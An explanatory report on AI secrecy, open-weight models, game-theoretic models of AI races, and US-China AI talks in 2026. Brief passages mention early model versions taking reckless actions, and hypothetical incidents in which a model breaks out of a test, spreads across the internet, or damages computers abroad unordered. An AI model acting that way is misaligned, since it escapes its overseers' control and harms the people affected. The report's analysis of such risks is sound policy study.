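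An attacker who learned the details could exploit them before everyone had switched to safer encryption. But Anthropic does not keep all such work secret. A few days earlier, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), it had announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, and independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Anthropic has also published papers on that kind of cryptography. This suggests that practical danger strongly influenced what it withheld.

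Rivalry between states is harder to rule out. The companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, and pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to America's "commercial leadership and our national security". A government might want such a weakness kept secret to protect its citizens or to spy on other countries, and outsiders cannot tell which.

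Secrecy also had drawbacks. Caputo and colleagues describe a week in which mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

### Chinese open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025. At the end of that month, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI might publish its research. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). OpenAI released two open-weight models that August but kept the weights of its strongest models private.

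Chinese developers took the lead in open weights. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. But they thought GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, could do many of the tasks, including programming, that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue.

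China's government presents openness in AI as its policy. Xi Jinping emphasized openness in a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, and observers widely took him to mean open-source and open-weight models. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls these models central to China's global AI strategy. Xi also said AI must always stay under human control, which some experts took as a hint that China might restrict open-weight models if they caused security problems.

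Companies can also have selfish reasons to release their models openly. Free weights help a company that is behind win users, and they spread its technology without requiring it to supply the chips that users need to run the model. Commercial interest and national rivalry can therefore give Chinese companies reasons to release their models, even though the same motives give American companies reasons to keep theirs closed.

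The newest estimate comes from Raschka (2026), who measured in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by proprietary ones. By this measure, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report, covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap between Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier at four months.

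The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Such comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released, like those that found the cryptographic weaknesses, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best models in existence.

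### The case for and against open weights

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's inner workings, change it and repeat each other's experiments without asking the developer. Sutskever conceded in 2023 that more people studying the models "would be good", and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that reason. Schmidt's objection still applies, though, if a developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data secret.

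Open weights also make power less concentrated. A business or government that has its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that an American company will raise the price or cut off access. People who cannot afford the compute to run a large model benefit less, but they can still choose among competing companies that will run it for them.

The main argument against open weights is that, after release, the developer can't monitor how people use the model, fix a dangerous fault in every copy or stop users from removing the safeguards. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software. But they argued that the risk of extreme misuse might outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models, and that developers should then keep those models closed, at least at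 first. They also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as sharing models without fully releasing them.

A delay of several months matters most when defenders can use the time. If the gap in cybersecurity persists, withholding the weights of a model that is good at hacking gives defenders about half a year before anyone can download an equivalent. They can fix many flaws by then, although Anthropic reported in June that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Half a year would be much less useful against a model that could help someone create a deadly virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine or treatment usually takes longer than fixing software. The case for open weights is therefore stronger when defenders can prepare for a model's dangerous abilities in time.

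Sutskever predicted in 2023 that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but people still disagree. The United States considered acting against Chinese open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3 but had not done so by September, partly because American technology companies objected.

### What developers still publish about safety

Developers still publish a great deal about how their models behave. Anthropic's 200-plus-page system card for Mythos Preview covers tests for dangerous biological knowledge, deception and the ability to evade safeguards, and describes reckless actions by early versions of the model. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model. Anthropic wrote much less about how it built the model, and described the training data only as a proprietary mix of public, private and AI-generated material.

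OpenAI publishes similar assessments and describes its risk management in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international reporting scheme. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its "High" level of dangerous capability, and before it further develops a model that reaches its "Critical" level.

The law now requires some of this disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for frontier developers, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that Anthropic had wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. Amodei now considers transparency insufficient and wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Illinois will require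 independent audits from January 2028. Outsiders who can read a company's test results but can't use the model have to trust that the company chose the right tests and reported them fairly.

The argument for sharing safety methods applies to countries as well as companies. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress proposed that the United States and China jointly commit to publishing their latest research on alignment and control. Publishing American research could help even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could build the methods into the open-weight models they release worldwide.

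## Why a race lowers safety: the 2013 model

Much of the case for secrecy depends on the idea that developers cut corners on safety when rivals are close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, turned that idea into a short mathematical model. In the model, teams choose to risk a disaster even though they all want to avoid one.

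### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

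A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 point to a team's score, which is a small gain if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but decides almost every race if the range is 0 to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues thought the technology largely determined *μ*, though funders could favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

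The model's predictions are Nash equilibria, meaning sets of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

If teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, they are all in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the real situation in 2013, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

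If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, because either team's AI would succeed with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more highly. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety while the gain exceeds the cost, and stop when the two are equal:

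*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

This holds when *μ* is less than *en*. If *μ* is larger, every team chooses complete safety.

When *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose *s* = 0.2, which raises the risk to 80 percent. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk drops from 50 percent to zero.

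### Why more information can raise the risk

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the weakest teams take the biggest risks. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. For two teams with *e* = 1, that is *x*/2. When *μ* = 1, the strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the same level every team chooses when no team knows any capabilities, and all weaker teams choose less.

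When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth almost *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, which means *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

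The leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is greater than *e*. A leader that chose more safety than this would tempt the runner-up to overtake it.

With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
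| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that does not know how far ahead or behind it is has to consider every possible gap, and in most cases a small cut in safety would not change who wins. When two teams know they are almost level, they also know that a small cut will decide the race. Public information makes a team with a large lead safer, but in these examples that does not offset the extra danger in close races.

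Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on enmity (*e*) and on how much capability matters (*μ*). With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams face a 33 percent risk of disaster if each knows only its own capability and a 42 percent risk if everything is public. The risk is higher with public information because a strong leader also takes risks if the runner-up is close, whereas with private information a reckless team can win only if all the teams are weak. Armstrong and colleagues saw a case for secrecy in such situations, but warned that it could make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

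### Less hostility or a longer lead

The formula *Δ*/*e* supports two strategies, reducing enmity and widening the lead. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. Either halving enmity or doubling the lead raises it to 0.5. The two strategies are also equivalent on average. For two teams with public capabilities and *e* = 1, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent, and so does doubling *μ*, which doubles the typical lead.

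Armstrong and colleagues did not make this comparison. They advised reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, and summed this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They also favoured mergers because fewer teams usually meant less risk. They did not recommend helping the leader get further ahead, although someone could use their formula to argue for it.

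Efforts to lengthen the lead and efforts to reduce enmity can undermine each other. A leader that lengthens its lead by obstructing a rival may make the rival more hostile, and if lead and enmity both grow by half, safety stays the same. Sharing technology may reduce enmity but also shorten the lead. We also cannot enter a real lead, such as America's over China, into the formula in months, because the model's lead is in the same units as safety.

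The formula includes how much the runner-up would mind losing, but not how much the leader would. A leader's goodwill therefore helps only if it makes defeat less bad for the runner-up. The leader could promise to share the winnings, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the 2013 formulas to such a promise. If several rivals have different levels of enmity, the most dangerous one may be far behind but desperate not to lose.

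### Luck, and disasters caused by the loser

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), so a higher score only improves a team's chances. They call a race decisive if small differences in score have a large effect on who wins. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to improve a team's chances of winning. In the most decisive case, where luck plays no part, their model gives the 2013 result *Δ*/*e*.

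The effect of information also depends on how much luck influences the race. In one simulation, public information is more dangerous than private information only if a score advantage of 0.1 gives a team at least about a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that threshold, making capabilities public is safer, since a team that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

"Racing to the Precipice" uses the Cold War to illustrate how public information about rivals' capabilities could prevent a race or start one. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, hurried to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which publicly proved that the Soviet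 Union was slightly ahead in space, started the space race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous system before the race is over. Everyone then takes fewer precautions, because each side's caution does less to protect it. In their model, a state that fears disaster more than its rival still lowers its precautions when the two race.

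Their summary of another model, which became *Safety Not Guaranteed*, weakens the case for a longer lead. In that model, a leader and a laggard compete over time, and a wider gap between them reduces the risk if enmity is low but increases it if enmity is high. Bitter rivals are the most likely to seek a longer lead, yet between them it may fail to reduce the risk or even increase it.

### When disaster is worse than losing

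In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues studied two states that must either pause or race. Racing is faster but carries a 15 percent risk of disaster if the racer wins. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth *W* less, and a disaster reduces the payoff by *C*, which can be greater than 1.

For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give the following results:

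- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other does, but to race if the other races. The outcome depends on trust.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If one state is ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, polls and new government institutes to argue that opinion is moving towards a higher *C*. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows concern more clearly than willingness to give up an advantage. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

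The 2013 model can also represent a very severe disaster. If disaster is scored as 0 and success as 1, enmity is *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*). When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), making disaster more severe by raising *C* from 1 to 9 lowers *e* from 0.5 to 0.1. Two states that hate each other can therefore have low enmity in the model's sense, provided they fear disaster much more than defeat. Persuading a rival that the danger is real may improve safety as much as better relations would.

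*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the American research organization RAND, uses that framework. The essay replies that if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, any risk of disaster above 10 percent makes building AI alone worse than a joint pause. Each side would then keep to a pause if it were sure the other would too, so the hard part is verification. One commenter objected that leaders might value winning much more than the essay assumes, since superintelligence could save them from ageing and death.

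### Resources, time and common rules

In the 2013 model, a team gives up one point of score for each point of safety, and no government can make all the teams slow down together. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts resources towards speed, which agrees with the 2013 result. In a large enough market, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

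Some of the policy results are less obvious. Restricting compute can reduce safety when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources can put more into both safety and speed. A cautious public project can make private firms more careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time to the model. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so slower progress gives researchers longer to prepare for each new level of capability. In the main scenario, three competing laboratories go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a single rule, set in the laboratories' joint interest, limited how much compute each could use to make AI more capable, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

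Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model until laboratories chose to race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is more useful for comparing policies. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, reduces the risk only to 53.6 percent. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment, but Gan's result suggests that such a commitment is a poor substitute for a rule that binds everyone.

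The two models have different implications for openness. In the 2013 model, publication that eliminates the lead also eliminates safety, because *Δ*/*e* falls to zero. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every finding at once slow to the pace of the common rule, since none of them can get ahead by working faster. Real publication is partial and delayed, so it could bring rivals close together while still rewarding the fastest, as in the 2013 model.

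*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition can lead firms to release products prematurely, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In the 2013 model, each team makes one choice and cannot change it. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that this leaves out how teams adapt to each other, as well as rewards and punishments, such as giving more help to a careful rival or refusing to share knowledge with a careless one.

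*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and both firms are in danger whenever the leader's capabilities are ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

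In this model, information can reduce the risk by letting each firm make its own restraint depend on the other's. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts, and pacing is harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Low trust has the same effect, since a firm gains little by stopping if it thinks its rival never will. Better detection does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

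*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such races by pairing more than 300 participants in a repeated game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Neither of these last two comparisons was planned in advance, and the evidence for the effect of falling behind was weaker. The game also leaves out the shared danger, since players who took risks endangered only their own winnings.

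## What governments have agreed on AI, from shared principles to US-China talks

In the models described above, rivals take fewer risks if they are less hostile, can see one another slow down, or must all follow the same rule. Companies can arrange some of this among themselves, but only governments can arrange it for whole countries. Governments can cooperate at four levels, each more demanding than the one before.

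| Level | What governments do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Declare the same aims | Very little, since it is hard to show that anyone has broken a general promise |
| Information exchange | Tell each other about risks, incidents or safety methods | They may reveal their weaknesses or capabilities |
| Common testing | Test models by the same methods, or let each other's experts do so, and accept the results | They give outsiders access to valuable models |
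| Binding limits | Accept a legal duty not to build or use certain systems | They give up a possible advantage and need a way to catch cheats |

The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI in 2024. It commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it exempts national defence and sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

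### Early promises

The first proposals for cooperation came from the AI safety field. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Developers could adopt it voluntarily at first, and governments might later make it law.

The last of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published after its January 2017 meeting, used almost the same words but added that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Other principles called on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The institute kept only the principles that at least 90 percent of attendees supported. Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever signed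 them, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018. The principles didn't require signatories to do anything specific, which probably made it easier for rivals to sign the same text.

OpenAI made a more definite promise in its Charter of April 2018. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions.

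In the 2013 race model, such a promise would lengthen the leader's lead without making anyone work faster. If the runner-up withdraws, the leader only has to stay ahead of the team in third place, so it can take more precautions. But this works only if the leader can rely on the promise in advance, and OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI. By 2026 Anthropic and Google had models about as capable as OpenAI's, and OpenAI was still competing with both. The Charter did not exclude foreign projects, but it is hard to imagine the US government letting an American company help a Chinese one finish AGI.

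Companies also tried to cooperate across borders. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice. Baidu joined in October 2018 but left in 2020, although participants at the 2019 San Francisco meeting had hoped that such contacts could survive political tensions.

Academic contacts lasted longer. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held an unofficial, or "Track 2", dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can discuss subjects that officials avoid, and they still know each other when official talks resume.

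Governments agreed on their first shared principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019, when six non-member countries joined the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in endorsing them. A month later the G20, which includes China, adopted principles based on the OECD's. Both texts dealt more with fairness, transparency and accountability than with losing control of AI systems.

### From Bletchley to Paris

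In 2016, the Obama White House concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Agreement on the dangers of frontier models peaked in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognized that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to keep meeting.

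The Bletchley Declaration set out only shared principles. On the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and several leading companies agreed, without China, that governments should help test new frontier models. The United States and Britain set up AI safety institutes, which both have since renamed. In November 2024, they and several partners formed an international network to compare their testing methods, but China was not a member. The United States and China, which have the most capable developers, therefore agreed on the danger but did not test models together.

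China and the United States held their own talks. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides did not hold a second round under Biden. In Lima in November 2024, however, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle had no means of enforcement, but it concerned one clear decision, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

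The next American administration was less willing to talk about safety. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government had almost the opposite objection. It thought the text did too little to address national security and lacked practical detail on global governance, so its refusal did not necessarily mean that it cared less about the risks.

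In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity. It covers adoption by small businesses, use in public services and demand for energy, and does not contain the word "safety". In 2023 the same group had agreed on a code of conduct that asked developers to identify and reduce the risks of advanced models. Practice changed less than the wording did, because American and British government testers continued to examine frontier models. But governments had stopped treating catastrophic risk as the main reason to meet. The declaration that the United States and China both endorsed at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI in terms general enough for almost any government to accept.

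### The meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026

Official talks between the United States and China resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced on May 19 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Specialists who assessed the visit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

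MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended a modest dialogue in which the two countries would exchange technical practices without negotiating. They wanted each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because the 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled. The delegations would discuss cyberattacks, misuse of AI to make weapons, and unreliable systems, but not export controls, policy on open-source models, or access to American models. This narrow agenda makes another quarrel over restrictions less likely, but it also excludes most of what each country might offer the other in return for restraint, so the talks would not easily lead to an agreement on limits.

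American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By the end of the visit, on September 25, the two presidents had agreed to set up the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

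Each government published its own account. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released a list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. They are nearly identical, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026".

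The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls them the "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and now uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the American name does not mean the talks are only about machines more capable than people. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list uses only "AI".

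The dialogue and the channel are both ways to exchange information. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Neither president had agreed to restrain his country's developers. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described how Xi urged at the White House that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Trump was reluctant because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

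### What counts as an incident

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on the hotline in June 1963, with an annex specifying the cables and equipment, and the hotline was working ten weeks later. The agreement on AI incidents is much vaguer. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to count or what each country would tell the other.

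An AI incident is harder to define than a missile launch. A model might break out of a test, hackers might steal its weights, or an AI agent might damage computers abroad without anyone ordering it to. A government that reports such an event reveals a weakness, and perhaps a capability its rival did not know about. It might prefer to wait until it understands what happened. But if a model is spreading across the internet, the other country needs to know at once. A warning could also keep that country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

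Some Chinese participants wanted to settle these questions in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the November agenda from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiating team. They explained that there had been too little time in September for specifics. The article proposes three subjects:

- **Grading risks.** The two countries would agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
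- **Reporting incidents.** They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if a country fails to report one.
- **Widening the talks.** Chinese representatives would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

A shared definition of serious risk would be a first step towards common testing, because two governments cannot compare test results if they disagree about which ones are alarming. Consequences for failing to report an incident would make using the channel obligatory, but would not limit what anyone can build. The article also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could build trust and institutions with China first, since the federal government might move slowly. A state cannot speak for American intelligence agencies or the military, so it could contribute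 more to shared safety standards than to handling emergencies.

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Exchanging testing methods is useful but falls short of common testing, because each country could learn from the other's methods and still keep its results secret.

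### Shenzhen and what followed

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power. The presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen during an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two were warm towards each other and hugged briefly, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued.

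The best-known result of the meeting comes from one American official, Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first version would require a person to take part in every decision to fire, while under the second a commander could order an attack and leave AI to choose the targets, or an air-defence system could fire automatically in a small clash.

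The published Chinese accounts of the meeting don't mention an agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", but he doesn't mention weapons. A longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump listed superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. China may well accept the principle of human control over military AI, since it accepted a similar one for nuclear weapons in 2024. But this time only the United States has described the commitment, and as of November 28 neither country had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

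In Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (Bloomberg, November 2026). Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few of them.

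These positions are compatible if the aim is only to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, kept their hotline open while they built thousands of warheads. But the positions conflict if the aim is to slow the race, because new chip restrictions give China reason to think the United States would use any pause to get further ahead.

The public record of AI cooperation between the two governments in 2026 consists of announcements, not signed agreements:

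| Subject | What the governments have made public | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both announced it in May and September | Teams met just before the September summit; there was no public report of the November round by early December |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both announced in September that they would establish one | They have not published which incidents it covers |
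| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent described it on television; the Chinese accounts of the meeting leave it out | Neither country has explained how it would work |
| Military crisis communication | In September both militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | This is the only item that the governments have said will become a written agreement between them |

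On November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the US-China AI dialogue should cover next, still described the round as due that month. Its author, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such an agreement would go well beyond exchanging information, because it would commit each government to regulating its own companies.

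Trade talks have produced more visible results. The two governments' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13. Its task is to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that early results could build trust. The presidents plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, so a quarrel over tariffs could still disrupt the AI dialogue.

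### Cooperation beyond the two superpowers

China is also building an international organization for AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi spoke at the organization's launch. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

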